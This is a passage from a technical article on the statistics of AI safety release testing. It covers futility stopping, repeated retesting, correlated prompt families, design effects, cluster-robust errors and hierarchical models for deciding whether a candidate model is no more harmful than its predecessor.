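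The posterior gives the probability that this candidate is acceptable given these responses, which is what the developer needs to know. The error rate describes the procedure, and people who disagree with the developer's prior can still check it. This matters for a release decision because users and regulators have no particular reason to share the developer's beliefs about its own model.

A common compromise is to run a Bayesian analysis but choose its threshold to limit its error rate. In the method Lee describes, designers simulate many trials in which the truth lies exactly on the boundary of the null hypothesis, and choose a threshold at which no more than 2.5% of them succeed. Hagar and colleagues report that designers of Bayesian trials often choose thresholds to control conventional error rates. The FDA draft applies the same principles, including limits on the chance of a wrong conclusion,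 to Bayesian and conventional analyses. *Is control of type I error rate needed in Bayesian clinical trial* (2023) proposes replacing both conventional error rates with quantities based on posterior probabilities, such as the "false futility probability", the probability that a decision to stop for futility is wrong.

The dispute matters much less for a developer who stops early only for futility, because the rule can't raise the conventional error rate and the posterior is the same with or without it.

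### When the test looks for harm

Everything so far depends on the burden of proof being on the candidate. Many evaluators instead release a candidate unless they find a significant increase in harm. Success in such a test means detecting harm, so a developer that stops for futility clears the candidate early because the test is unlikely to detect harm.

Suppose each version has given 20 harmful responses after 400 prompts. In the non-inferiority test, predictive power is 82% and the test continues. In a test for any increase in harm, the chance of a significant result by the end is about 5%, so a futility rule with a 10% threshold stops the test and the developer releases the candidate. But the upper confidence bound on the difference is slightly above 3 points, so the data have not ruled out an increase in harm as large as the non-inferiority margin.

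The proof applies here too, but the effect on safety is the opposite, because a futility stop can only remove detections of harm and so can only make harmful releases more common. If a candidate is 3 points worse, the 10% rule raises the chance of missing it from about 22% to about 24%, and a 20% rule raises that chance to about 27%. The extra misses count as lost power in this test, so a developer who reports only that its Type I error rate is controlled will not mention them.

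A developer that uses a harm-detection test can still stop early when harm is evident. If it wants to limit false alarms, it needs to correct for repeated looks. To clear a candidate early, it needs a non-inferiority test with a threshold designed for early success.

### Stop, patch and retest

The 2.5% limit applies to one attempt with one candidate. A developer that stops a test will usually patch the model and try again. If every version remains at the margin despite the patches, and each test uses new prompts, the chance that at least one of ten complete tests passes is 22%.

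Futility stopping slightly lowers the risk of false certification in each attempt, but it also reduces the number of prompts each attempt uses. Ten complete tests use 10,000 prompts per version. Under the 10% rule, a candidate at the margin uses 640 on average, so the same 10,000 prompts allow 15 or 16 attempts, and the chance of at least one false certification rises to about 30%. Futility stopping can therefore increase false certification over a whole development cycle if the developer uses the saved prompts for more attempts, even though it can't do so in any single test.

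Zhang and colleagues simulated an extreme version of this search. They created up to 100 candidates, all slightly beyond the tolerance, and scored each on 2,048 examples at a 5% error level. With 100 candidates and no correction, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the error level by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The candidates' results were independent, which is close to the worst case. Successive patches of one model tested on the same prompts would tend to pass or fail together, so chance alone would produce fewer false releases.

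Reusing prompts creates a different risk, because engineers may patch the model using the prompts it failed. A candidate with a true harm rate of 8% gives about 80 harmful responses in 1,000. If the incumbent gave 50, fixing 20 of those 80 would be enough to pass, even if the candidate became no safer on any other prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a repair after a failed test as a new attempt that needs new data, unless the developer planned a valid sequence of tests in advance.

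New prompts remove the overfitting, but each attempt is still another chance to pass by luck, so the developer also has to divide its error budget. With five planned attempts, it could test each at 0.5%, which keeps the total risk within 2.5%. The power of each attempt would fall from 87% to 69%, and getting back to 87% would take about 1,440 prompts per version. If the developer doesn't know how many attempts it will need, it could give the first attempt half the budget, the second half of what remains, and so on. The first attempt would then have 80% power and the second 72%. An attempt that stops for futility still uses up its share, because the candidate could have passed if its first 400 prompts had gone better.

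Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to avoid dividing the budget when several candidates are ready at once. The developer can put them in a fixed order beforehand and test each at the full level, ending at the first failure. A harmful candidate can then be certified only if the first harmful one in the order passes, and the chance of that is no more than the level of a single test. A futility stop has to count as a failure, so an unlucky start for the first candidate can rule out all the others. Alternatively, the developer can compare the candidates as often as it likes on separate development prompts, choose one, and test only that one on unused prompts.

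## What goes wrong when test prompts resemble one another?

The 2.5% limit on false certification holds only if the developer has the right standard error, and the running example's formula for it comes from the binomial model. This model treats every prompt as a yes-or-no trial with the same chance of a harmful response. The trials must also be independent, meaning that for a version with a given harm rate, the result on one prompt does not help predict the result on the next.

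Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this model to work out what safety benchmarks of different sizes can establish. Suppose a developer passes a version only if it gives no harmful responses. A version with a true harm rate of 1% then has a $0.99^{299}$ chance, just under 5%, of passing a test of 299 prompts. Kaur requires the trials to be "approximately independent", but in many safety tests they probably aren't.

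### Why similar prompts fail together

An evaluator who needs 1,000 prompts will rarely write 1,000 unrelated ones, because it is quicker to put ten harmful requests into each of 100 jailbreak templates, or to reword each of 100 requests ten times. If the candidate treats one template as a request for help with a novel, it will probably answer several of the ten harmful requests in that template. Agentic tests have the same weakness when many tasks share one simulated company network, because a candidate that treats the network as a training exercise may attack it in every task.

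Repeated responses to one prompt are even more alike, because they differ only in the model's random choice of words. A developer who collects five responses to each of 200 prompts gets 1,000 responses but tries only 200 prompts.

Results can also be correlated because the same judge scores every response. If the judge mistakes detailed refusals about chemistry for harmful answers, it will make the same mistake on many chemistry prompts. An error that affects all of the candidate's responses, such as misreading its new writing style, is worse because it biases the overall result. That bias doesn't shrink with more prompts, and allowing for correlation won't remove it.

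### Differences in difficulty are harmless on their own

The binomial model seems to require equally difficult prompts, but it doesn't if the developer draws the prompts independently and runs each one once. Suppose half the prompts in the pool have a 10% chance of producing a harmful response and the other half never produce one. A prompt drawn at random still has a 5% chance. In general, let $P$ be the chance of a harmful response to a randomly drawn prompt, and let $p$ be its average over the pool. The variance of a single result $X$ is then

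$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = E[P(1-P)] + \mathrm{Var}(P) = p(1-p).$$

The first term is the variance from randomness in the model's response, and the second is the variance from differences in prompt difficulty. They add up to the binomial variance, $p(1-p)$, so the ordinary standard error already accounts for hard and easy prompts. That standard error is no longer correct when one draw of $P$ applies to several prompts, as when they share a template.

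Repeated prompts were too rare to matter much on Chatbot Arena, a website where people type in their own prompts, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, recalculated the uncertainty for pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, allowing votes on the same prompt to be correlated in any way. The median inflation factor was 1.000 and the 99th percentile was below 1.001, because more than 99.9% of the same-prompt groups contained a single vote. However, Lee grouped votes by exact prompt, so two users who asked for the same poem in different words counted as unrelated. We can therefore infer little from this result about a test set full of paraphrases.

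Whether differences between families count as chance depends on what the developer wants to conclude. If it wants to know only how the candidate behaves on these 100 templates, the choice of templates adds no uncertainty, because any repeat of the test would use the same ones. If the templates stand for a larger set, a different 100 could have given a different harm rate. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, draws the same distinction for collections with several texts by each author. Attackers will invent new templates after the release, so a safety evaluator normally has to treat the templates as a sample.

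### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between families:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{between}}}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{between}} + \mathrm{Var}_{\text{within}}}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0, knowing a prompt's family doesn't help predict its result. If $\rho$ is 1, all prompts in a family give the same result.

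Even a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$ makes harmful responses cluster within families. If the harm rate $p$ is 5%, a candidate that has given a harmful response to one prompt in a family has a 14.5% chance, or $p + \rho(1-p)$, of giving a harmful response to another. If the prompts were independent, about 60 of 100 ten-prompt families would produce no harmful responses and about one would produce three or more. With $\rho = 0.1$ and family harm rates that follow a beta distribution, about 70 would produce none and about five would produce three or more.

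To find the effect on the standard error, consider the total number of harmful responses in a family of $m$ prompts. Each result has variance $\sigma^2$, and the covariance between any two results is $\rho\sigma^2$. The variance of the total is therefore $m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$, compared with $m\sigma^2$ for independent prompts. The ratio between the two is the design effect:

$$DE = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

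Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

In the running example, suppose the prompts come in families of ten and $\rho$ is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so 1,000 prompts carry as much information as about 526 independent ones. Adding prompts to the same families does little to make up the loss. With 20 prompts in each of the 100 families, the developer would pay for 2,000 prompts and have an effective sample of 690. Spreading 2,000 prompts over 200 families of ten would give an effective sample of 1,053. However many prompts the developer added to the original 100 families, the effective sample would stay below 1,000, which is the number of families divided by $\rho$.

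If families differ in size, Anglin follows the survey statistician Leslie Kish and uses the average size for $m$ as a reasonable approximation. The approximation works badly when one family is far larger than the rest. With 900 unrelated prompts and one family of 100, the average size is 1.1 and the formula gives a design effect of 1.01. The actual design effect at $\rho = 0.1$ is 1.99, because the correlated pairs of prompts are in the large family.

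Anglin simulated what happens when researchers ignore such groups. The simulated classifier labelled 90% of texts correctly on average, but its accuracy varied between authors, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.1. With about three texts per author, 95% intervals from a standard bootstrap, which treats all texts as independent, contained the true accuracy only about 92% of the time. The shortfall was larger with about 30 texts per author, where the design effect of 3.9 implies that the intervals would contain the true accuracy only about 68% of the time.

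The design effect describes variance, so it is less exact for tests that require zero harmful responses. Multiplying Kaur's 299 prompts by the design effect of 1.9 gives 568, but a direct calculation with the same families of ten and a beta distribution gives about 430. Bunching still makes a result with no harmful responses weaker evidence of safety, because a version's few harmful responses may all come from prompt families the evaluator never sampled.

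### What happens to the running example

Suppose each version gets its own 100 families and the developer runs them in random order, finishing one before starting the next. The first 400 prompts are then 40 complete families. The true standard error of the final gap is 1.34 percentage points instead of 0.975, and at the interim look it is 2.12 points instead of 1.54. A developer who hasn't noticed the families keeps using the smaller figures.

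The developer certifies the candidate if the final measured gap is less than about 1.1 points. A candidate that is worse by the full 3 points passes only if its measured gap falls about 1.9 points below its true gap. The developer believes this is a shortfall of 1.96 standard errors, which would happen 2.5% of the time. It is actually 1.42 standard errors, so the false certification rate rises to about 7.8%. Recalculating the standard error from the final harm rates doesn't help, because the ordinary formula still assumes independence.

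False stops rise for the same reason. Under the 10% threshold, the developer stops if the gap after 400 prompts is more than about 2.6 points. For an equally safe candidate, a gap of that size is 1.70 standard errors from zero if the prompts are independent, but only 1.23 if they come in these families. The false-stop rate therefore rises from 4.5% to about 10.9%. The rule also catches a candidate at the margin slightly less often, 57% of the time instead of 60%.

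The table shows how these errors depend on family size and the correlation within families. In each case, the developer runs 1,000 prompts per version, ignores the correlation and uses a 10% futility threshold.

| Family size | ρ | Design effect | Effective prompts per version | False certification | False stops, equally safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 1.0 | 1,000 | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 909 | 3.1% | 5.3% |
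| 10 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 690 | 5.2% | 7.9% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 | 7.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 270 | 15% | 19% |
| 50 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 169 | 21% | 24% |

False certification is the chance that a candidate at the margin passes the complete test with no interim look. All figures use the normal approximation, which is rough in the last row because each version has only 20 families there.

The extra false certifications come from an error in the final test, so the futility rule doesn't cause them and does little to prevent them. Stopping at the 10% threshold lowers the risk of false certification only from 7.8% to about 6.9%. With the futility rule in place, the share of equally safe candidates that pass also falls, from 85% to about 75%.

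A larger test can make false certification more likely. If the developer doubles every family to 20 prompts and still ignores the correlation, the calculated standard error falls much more than the true one, and the false certification rate rises to about 12%.

### How strong is the correlation in practice?

Measured correlations vary greatly between language-model evaluations, and the examples here come from outside safety testing. They show how large the problem can be but are less useful for choosing a value of $\rho$.

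In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four models with web search to recommend estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers in European cities. Each model answered each of 120 prompts five times, giving 2,400 responses, and Żatuchin recorded whether each response named an individual person. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258. With 20 responses per prompt, this gives a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 responses were worth about 407 independent ones. Żatuchin works for a company that studies how AI systems recommend businesses. The outcome is unrelated to harm, but the data have the same structure as those from a safety test that repeats each prompt many times.

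The correction also changed one of the study's conclusions. In nine pairs of matching prompts, the models named a person in 37% of responses to the English version and 16% of responses to the translation. A test that treated the 360 responses as independent gave a p-value of 0.0000073, but after allowing for the correlation, Żatuchin got 0.074, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The design effect varied between places, from 2.3 for the Polish prompts to 8.9 for the Baltic ones, so a single average could be quite wrong for one part of a test.

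If a developer ran 200 safety prompts five times each and the correlation was again 0.258, the 1,000 responses would provide about as much information as 490 independent ones. The true figure could easily be lower, because Żatuchin's 20 responses to each prompt came from four different models, and repeated responses from one model would probably agree more often.

When one model judges the same answer repeatedly, its judgments are even more strongly correlated. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched reference answers. Each model judged each answer ten times under each of three sets of instructions, giving 52,500 judgments. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between judgments of the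 same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Larger models showed no clear advantage.

Asking the same judge about an answer again adds little, because a judge that misjudges an answer usually does so every time. For the least correlated judge under the benchmark's standard instructions, going from ten judgments to 20 would raise the effective number of judgments from 1.81 to 1.89, and the formula's limit is 1.99 however many are added.

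This consistency can make a bad judge look accurate. Zhang and Martinez fitted a binomial model that estimates a judge's error rates from its repeated judgments, without human labels. Most answers received either no approvals or ten, which is the pattern the model predicts for a judge that rarely makes mistakes. The model underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 settings. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the rate calculated from human labels.

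A developer can avoid counting repeated judgments as separate evidence by giving each response one final score, but the judge may still make the same mistake on similar responses. Zhang and Martinez measured agreement on the same answer, so their figures don't show how common shared mistakes are across a prompt family.

### When both versions answer the same prompts

If the developer runs both versions on the same prompts, the test depends on the difference between the two results on each prompt, $D = X_C - X_I$. The developer therefore needs the intraclass correlation of $D$ rather than the correlation within each version's results.

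Within a family of prompts built from one template, the correlation among each version's results can be very different from the correlation among the differences between versions. If a template fools both versions equally often, each version's results are strongly correlated within that family, but subtracting one from the other removes the shared weakness. If the incumbent resists a template and the candidate has lost that resistance, most of the non-zero differences in the family have the same sign, and the evaluator's choice of that template has a large effect on the result.

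If the two versions have the same harm rate and the same $\rho$, the correlation of the paired difference is

$$\rho_D = \frac{\rho - \rho_{CI}}{1 - r}.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two versions' results on the same prompt, and $\rho_{CI}$ is the correlation between the candidate's result on one prompt and the incumbent's result on a different prompt in the same family. Take $\rho = 0.1$ and $r = 0.5$. If the versions share all their family weaknesses, $\rho_{CI}$ is also 0.1 and $\rho_D$ is zero. If they share none, $\rho_D$ is 0.2, twice the correlation within either version. In that case the design effect for families of ten is 2.8, so 1,000 shared prompts give about as much information as 357 independent ones. Pairing therefore reduces the effect of families when the two versions have the same weaknesses, and can increase it when they don't.

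In Żatuchin's data, comparisons between the four models were more precise because all four answered the same prompts. Applying the design effect of 5.90 to these comparisons would therefore have corrected them in the wrong direction.

Kotawala measured the correlation of the paired difference for the top ten models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Kotawala treated each subject as a family, with an average of about 859 questions per family. For the nine pairs of adjacently ranked models, the median correlation was only 0.001, but in families that large it produced a median design effect of 1.88. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, a correlation of 0.036 produced a design effect of 31.5.

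Those two models differed by 6.6 percentage points. If the questions were independent, 432 of them would be enough to detect that gap reliably, but with the correction the number rose to 13,621, more than the whole benchmark contains. The gap came mainly from particular subjects, so the result depended heavily on which subjects the benchmark included. After the correction, the benchmark was too small to reliably separate six of the nine pairs of models, up from four.

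These figures depend on how the evaluator defines a family. When Kotawala assigned questions to 14 groups at random, the correlation disappeared and the count returned to four. Splitting each subject in half gave five, and grouping questions by difficulty gave nine. The individual correlations are also uncertain because there are only 14 subjects. Kotawala presents the analysis as a sensitivity check rather than a precise correction.

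Safety tests of successive versions may well resemble the pair ranked fourth and fifth. Developers often train a new version against particular kinds of attack, so its improvements are likely to be concentrated in the families that use them. Any new weakness may also be concentrated, for instance in one language or one style of role-play. The two versions could then agree on nearly every prompt, with their few disagreements coming from a handful of templates.

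## How can the stopping rule allow for correlated prompts?

When prompts are correlated, the developer has to correct the standard error in both the final test and the interim forecast. With families of ten prompts and a within-family correlation ρ of 0.1, every standard error in the running example is multiplied by √1.9, or about 1.38.

At the interim look, the candidate has given 28 harmful responses and the incumbent 20. The table shows the predictive power with and without each correction.

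| | Forecast treats prompts as independent | Forecast allows for families |
|---|---|---|
| Final test ignores families | 22% | 29% |
| Final test allows for families | 9% | 16% |

Correcting the final test makes it stricter. The candidate can now give at most 3 more harmful responses than the incumbent in 1,000 prompts, instead of 10, so it would have to give at least 5 fewer than the incumbent over the last 600. Correcting the forecast raises the candidate's chance of passing here, because results that bunch by family vary more, which makes a recovery of that size more likely. Together, the corrections lower predictive power from 22% to 16%, so a developer with a 20% threshold would stop instead of continuing. A developer with a 10% threshold would continue in either case, but would stop after correcting only the final test, which lowers predictive power to 9%.

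The corrected final test reduces false certification from 7.8% to 2.5%, but it also lowers an equally safe candidate's chance of passing from 87% to about 61%. False stops rise slightly because the pass mark is harder to reach. Under a 10% threshold, the corrected rule stops about 12% of equally safe candidates, compared with 10.9% when the developer ignores the families.

Only more data can restore the power. The table assumes that ρ stays at 0.1 whatever the family size.

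| Prompts per family | Power with 1,000 prompts per version | Prompts per version for 87% power | Families per version for 87% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 84% | 1,100 | 550 |
| 5 | 74% | 1,400 | 280 |
| 10 | 61% | 1,900 | 190 |
| 20 | 44% | 2,900 | 145 |

Smaller families need fewer model calls but more templates, which someone has to invent. If a new template costs $C$ and each response costs $c$ to produce and score, the cheapest family size is

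$$m = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

At 50 cents a response and $5 a template, this gives nine or ten prompts per family, or three if templates also cost 50 cents.

### Family averages

The simplest fix is to treat each family as a single observation. Suppose the candidate's 28 harmful responses came from 14 of its 40 families: five families gave one each, five gave two, three gave three and one gave four. The developer calculates the harm rate in each of the 40 families, takes the standard deviation of those rates and divides it by √40. The standard error of the candidate's harm rate is then 1.76 percentage points, compared with 1.28 from the binomial formula.

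Families of different sizes need a more general formula. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe the usual one, which adds a term for every pair of results in the same family:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{\text{families}}\;\sum_{i \ne j}(y_i - \bar y)(y_j - \bar y).$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for an acceptable one, $\bar y$ is the overall harm rate and $N$ is the number of prompts. At a harm rate of 5%, a pair of harmful responses adds about 0.90 to the sum, and a mixed pair subtracts about 0.05. The standard error therefore grows when harmful responses fall in the same families. Statisticians call this a cluster-robust standard error.

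For the interim forecast, the developer calculates this standard error from the first 40 families and multiplies it by √(40/100) to predict the final standard error. The final test uses a standard error recalculated from all 100 families. If both versions answer the same prompts, the developer averages the difference between the versions' results within each family, then calculates the standard errors in the same way.

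The critical value of 1.96 must also be higher when there are few families. Anglin found that accurate intervals for grouped texts require both an effective sample size and the right degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of groups rather than the number of texts. The critical value is 1.97 with 100 families per version, 2.10 with ten, and 2.31 with five. A developer who kept using 1.96 with five families per version would falsely certify about 4.3% of candidates at the margin, even if the family averages were normally distributed.

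Family averages suit the final test because they require no assumption about why prompts fail together. At the interim look, however, a few families can strongly affect the estimated ρ. If the family with four harmful responses had given only one, and three families with none had given one each, the total would still be 28, but the estimated ρ would fall from 0.10 to 0.05.

### A correlation from earlier tests

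The developer can instead take ρ from earlier tests and use it to calculate the design effect. They then multiply the binomial standard error by the square root of the design effect, in both the forecast and the final test. The developer can make this correction before running any prompts, and it still works when the new test has too few families to estimate ρ.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this approach on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics problems that generates many variants from each template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Ordinary 95% intervals were equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from 15 other questions and used this estimate to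 widen the intervals. The wider intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time on the designs with few templates.

The correction worked less well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10. Jailbreak tests often use the same kind of score, counting a prompt as a failure if any of several attacks succeeds. A developer would have to validate the correction separately for such a test.

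Results from earlier versions of a model can provide the estimate of ρ at no extra cost. Qiu tested a similar approach on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 coding tasks from 12 software repositories. Results from ten randomly chosen systems predicted, to within 3%, the loss of precision for a typical other system when its tasks came from two or more repositories. But the correlation varied considerably between systems, with most values between 0.007 and 0.073. A candidate with one new weakness could likewise have a much higher ρ than its predecessors.

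The families used to estimate ρ should match the sources of random variation in the new test. In another of Qiu's experiments, ρ was 0.40 when mathematics problems with the same subject and difficulty were treated as a family. But when every test contained the same mix of these families, ordinary intervals covered the true score 99% of the time. A safety developer who always includes the same share of prompts about cyberattacks, self-harm and other categories should estimate ρ within those categories.

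An error in ρ matters more in the final test than in the forecast, because an error in the forecast can't raise the risk of false certification. If the developer assumes that ρ is 0.1 and the true value is 0.2, the final test falsely certifies about 5.3% of candidates at the margin.

### A beta-binomial model of families

The beta-binomial calculation for independent prompts describes the developer's uncertainty about one overall harm rate. To allow for correlation, the developer adds a beta distribution for the real differences between families. Each family has its own harm rate, drawn from a Beta($a$, $b$) distribution, and the within-family correlation is

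$$\rho = \frac{1}{a+b+1}.$$

An average harm rate of 5% and a ρ of 0.1 correspond to Beta(0.45, 8.55).

The model gives different predictions for new families and for further prompts in families already seen. If a family has given $y$ harmful responses to $n$ prompts, the chance that the next response is harmful is $(a+y)/(a+b+n)$. This is 5% for a new family, 3.5% for a family with no harmful responses to its first four prompts, and 19% for one with two. Predicting a template's remaining prompts at the average rate would be wrong if the developer had already noticed that the template defeats the candidate.

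The interim forecast works by simulation:

1. Draw a plausible average harm rate for each version, and a plausible ρ, from their posterior distributions.
2. Draw a separate harm rate for every family that the developer has not yet run, and simulate its ten responses.
3. For any family that is only partly finished, simulate the remaining responses using its updated beta distribution.
4. Add the simulated responses to the real ones and apply the planned final test.

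The forecast is the share of simulations that end in certification. The final test could compare family averages, or it could use the same beta-binomial model and require a 97.5% posterior probability that the difference in average harm rates is below the margin. In Lee's terms, the forecast is predictive power in the first case and predictive probability in the second. Either way, the developer has to simulate the test it will use.

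Like the exact calculation for independent prompts, this model still works when neither version has given a harmful response. But the developer has to choose a prior for ρ, and a careless choice can sway the result. For example, a uniform prior from 0 to 1 has a mean of 0.5, which implies a design effect of 5.5 for families of ten.

### A hierarchical logistic model

Some test sets have more than one kind of family. If an evaluator puts each of 100 harmful requests into each of ten jailbreak templates, every prompt shares its request with nine others and its template with 99. A beta-binomial model can't easily represent both groupings, but a hierarchical logistic model can include an effect for each. In its simplest form, with only one kind of family, the model is

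$$\log\frac{p_{vj}}{1-p_{vj}} = \mu_v + u_{vj}, \qquad u_{vj} \sim N(0, \sigma^2),$$

where $p_{vj}$ is the harm rate of version $v$ in family $j$, $\mu_v$ is the version's central level and $u_{vj}$ is the family's departure from it. When both versions answer the same prompts, their family effects can be correlated, which allows for weaknesses that they share.

To forecast the final result, the developer draws $\mu_v$ and $\sigma$ from their posterior distributions, then draws a new effect for every unseen family. For each family already started, the developer uses its estimated effect. The simulation then continues as in the beta-binomial model.

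Setting the effects of unseen families to zero would seriously underestimate the average harm rate. With $\sigma$ at 1.3, a family in the middle of the distribution has a harm rate of about 2.6%, but the average over all families is about 5% because a few have very high rates. The final test should therefore compare harm rates averaged over families, rather than convert $\mu_v$ directly into a harm rate. Pilditch makes the same distinction in optstop, the software that stops a test once its estimate is precise enough.

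Optstop fits a logistic model of this kind to yes-or-no scores, treating each prompt as a family and the repeated responses to it as members. Pilditch compared this model with a beta-binomial model on simulated data and found almost identical estimates. But the beta-binomial model produced at least 120 times as many divergences, which are warnings that the fitting algorithm has failed to explore part of the posterior. The logistic model's greater reliability matters to a developer who has to refit the model at every interim look.

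Neither model's intervals contained the true average success rate as often as they should have. Pilditch simulated tests with 20, 50 or 100 prompts, ten responses per prompt and a correlation of about 0.09, close to the running example's. Except when the average success rate was exactly 0 or 100%, the nominal 94% intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time. The beta-binomial model did no better, even though the simulated data came from a beta-binomial process.

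Unseen prompts probably explain most of the shortfall in coverage. Optstop's interval describes the average over the prompts already sampled, but Pilditch checked it against the average over the whole population of prompts. In these simulations, the choice of prompts contributes as much variance as the randomness of the responses. Leaving out the variance from the choice of prompts makes the standard error too small by a factor of √2, which would reduce coverage from 94% to about 82%. Pilditch attributes the shortfall to finite-sample calibration and to the indirect way the method estimates the population average.

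An error this large would matter in a release decision. A non-inferiority test whose standard error is too small by a factor of √2 would falsely certify about 8% of candidates at the margin instead of 2.5%. Very low harm rates are also a problem, because optstop keeps each prompt's estimated rate between about 0.25% and 99.75% for numerical stability. If the true harm rate is 0.05%, the lower limit is five times too high.

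A developer who wants to use a hierarchical model in the final test should simulate complete tests, including the choice of families, for candidates exactly at the margin, and tighten the threshold until no more than 2.5% of these candidates pass. An easier option is to use the hierarchical model only in the forecast and compare family averages in the final test.

### How much information has the developer collected?

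After 400 of 1,000 prompts, the information fraction is 40% only if those prompts make up 40 complete families out of 100. Suppose the developer instead ran four prompts from every family. The design effect at the look would be 1.3 rather than 1.9, so the information fraction would be

$$t = \frac{400/1.3}{1000/1.9} \approx 0.58.$$

The developer would already have 58% of the planned information, because the remaining prompts would come only from families it had already seen. The same 2-point gap would then give a predictive power of about 7% instead of 16%. With a 10% threshold, the developer should stop, but it would continue if it counted prompts and took the information fraction to be 40%.

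*Interim data monitoring in cluster randomised trials* (Hemming, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example from E-MOTIVE, a trial designed to test a treatment for severe bleeding after childbirth in 80 health facilities. A cluster-randomised trial like this one assigns whole groups of patients, such as hospitals, to a treatment. If 2% of births had a poor outcome and the correlation within facilities was 0.05, the expected 95% interval for the outcome rate would run from 1.3% to 2.7% after 13% of births. It would be just as wide after 50%, because the additional births would come from the same facilities.

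Running four prompts from each family gives the developer more information at the look for the same number of calls, but the forecast must then account for the results already seen from each family. Running whole families is simpler. The first 40 can represent the other 60, provided the developer randomises the order of the families. If the developer ran them in the order its engineers wrote them, the oldest jailbreaks would come first, and both versions might already have been trained to resist those. If the test has fixed categories, the developer should randomise the families within each category and run the same proportion of each category before the look.

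Evaluation software may not do this automatically. According to Pilditch, AISI's inspect_ai framework can shuffle items but does not by default. Shuffling individual prompts would break up the families, and the information fraction at 400 prompts would then be about 56%.

Medical statisticians have studied interim analyses in cluster trials for more than 20 years. Zou (2002), in *Interim analyses for cluster randomization trials with binary outcomes*, addressed trials with yes-or-no outcomes, the case closest to a safety evaluation. Grayling, Wason and Mander (2017), in *Group sequential designs for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials*, adapted established interim methods to trials in which clusters start treatment at different times. Hemming and colleagues also cite an extension of conditional power to cluster trials, but they found little practical guidance on any of these methods.

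The usual forecasting formula assumes that the new information at each look is independent of the old. The formula still works for correlated prompts if the families are the same size, each contributes the same number of prompts, and the developer uses the corrected information fraction. But the independence assumption doesn't hold in general. Li and Jung (2022), in *Group sequential testing for cluster randomized trials with time‐to‐event endpoint*, proved that a standard test of survival times loses this independence when patients are clustered, and proposed a different information fraction. A developer with very uneven families should simulate the remaining test instead of using the formula.

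### Uncertain correlations and too few families

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of ρ. With 20 families of ten prompts and a true value of 0.1, the textbook standard error is about 0.06, and that formula assumes normally distributed results. The estimate would be even less precise if harmful responses were rare. The developer could easily get an estimate near zero and conclude that it didn't need a correction.

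Even large trials can't estimate the correlation precisely. E-MOTIVE expected to have data on about 165,000 births at its halfway point, yet an estimate of 0.02 would have had a 95% interval from about 0.014 to 0.026. The number of facilities needed depends heavily on the correlation. With a 2% outcome rate, 90% power would take 48 facilities at a correlation of 0.01, 72 at 0.02 and 132 at 0.05. Hemming and colleagues therefore planned to show the trial's monitoring committee its power under all plausible values. The table does the same for the running example, with 28 harmful responses against 20 at the interim look.

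| ρ | Predictive power | Planned power, equally safe | Candidate's final count needed to pass, relative to the incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 87% | At most 10 more |
| 0.05 | 18% | 72% | At most 6 more |
| 0.1 | 16% | 61% | At most 3 more |
| 0.2 | 14% | 45% | At least 2 fewer |
| 0.3 | 12% | 36% | At least 7 fewer |

Under a 10% threshold, the developer should continue for any correlation in the table, so it doesn't need a precise estimate to decide. Planned power depends much more on the correlation. If ρ turns out to be 0.3, the developer may prefer to add families rather than finish a test that an equally safe candidate would usually fail. Hemming and colleagues note that basing such a change on pooled results is safer.

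The normal approximation is a separate weakness. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, nominal 95% intervals covered the true score 92.5% of the time with 100 independent questions. With clustered questions, cluster-robust intervals also failed in small samples, although the simulated correlations were typically around 0.6, much stronger than 0.1. Rare harms add to the difficulty because most families produce no harmful responses, and if neither version produces any, the cluster-robust standard error is zero, like the binomial one.

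Braun (2003), in *A mixed model formulation for designing cluster randomized trials with binary outcomes*, also warns that standard sample-size formulas are inaccurate when a trial has few clusters. According to Hemming and colleagues, an analysis may need small-sample corrections when it has fewer than about 40 clusters. The running example has 80 families at the look, counting both versions, but 1,000 prompts in families of 50 would provide only 16 by then.

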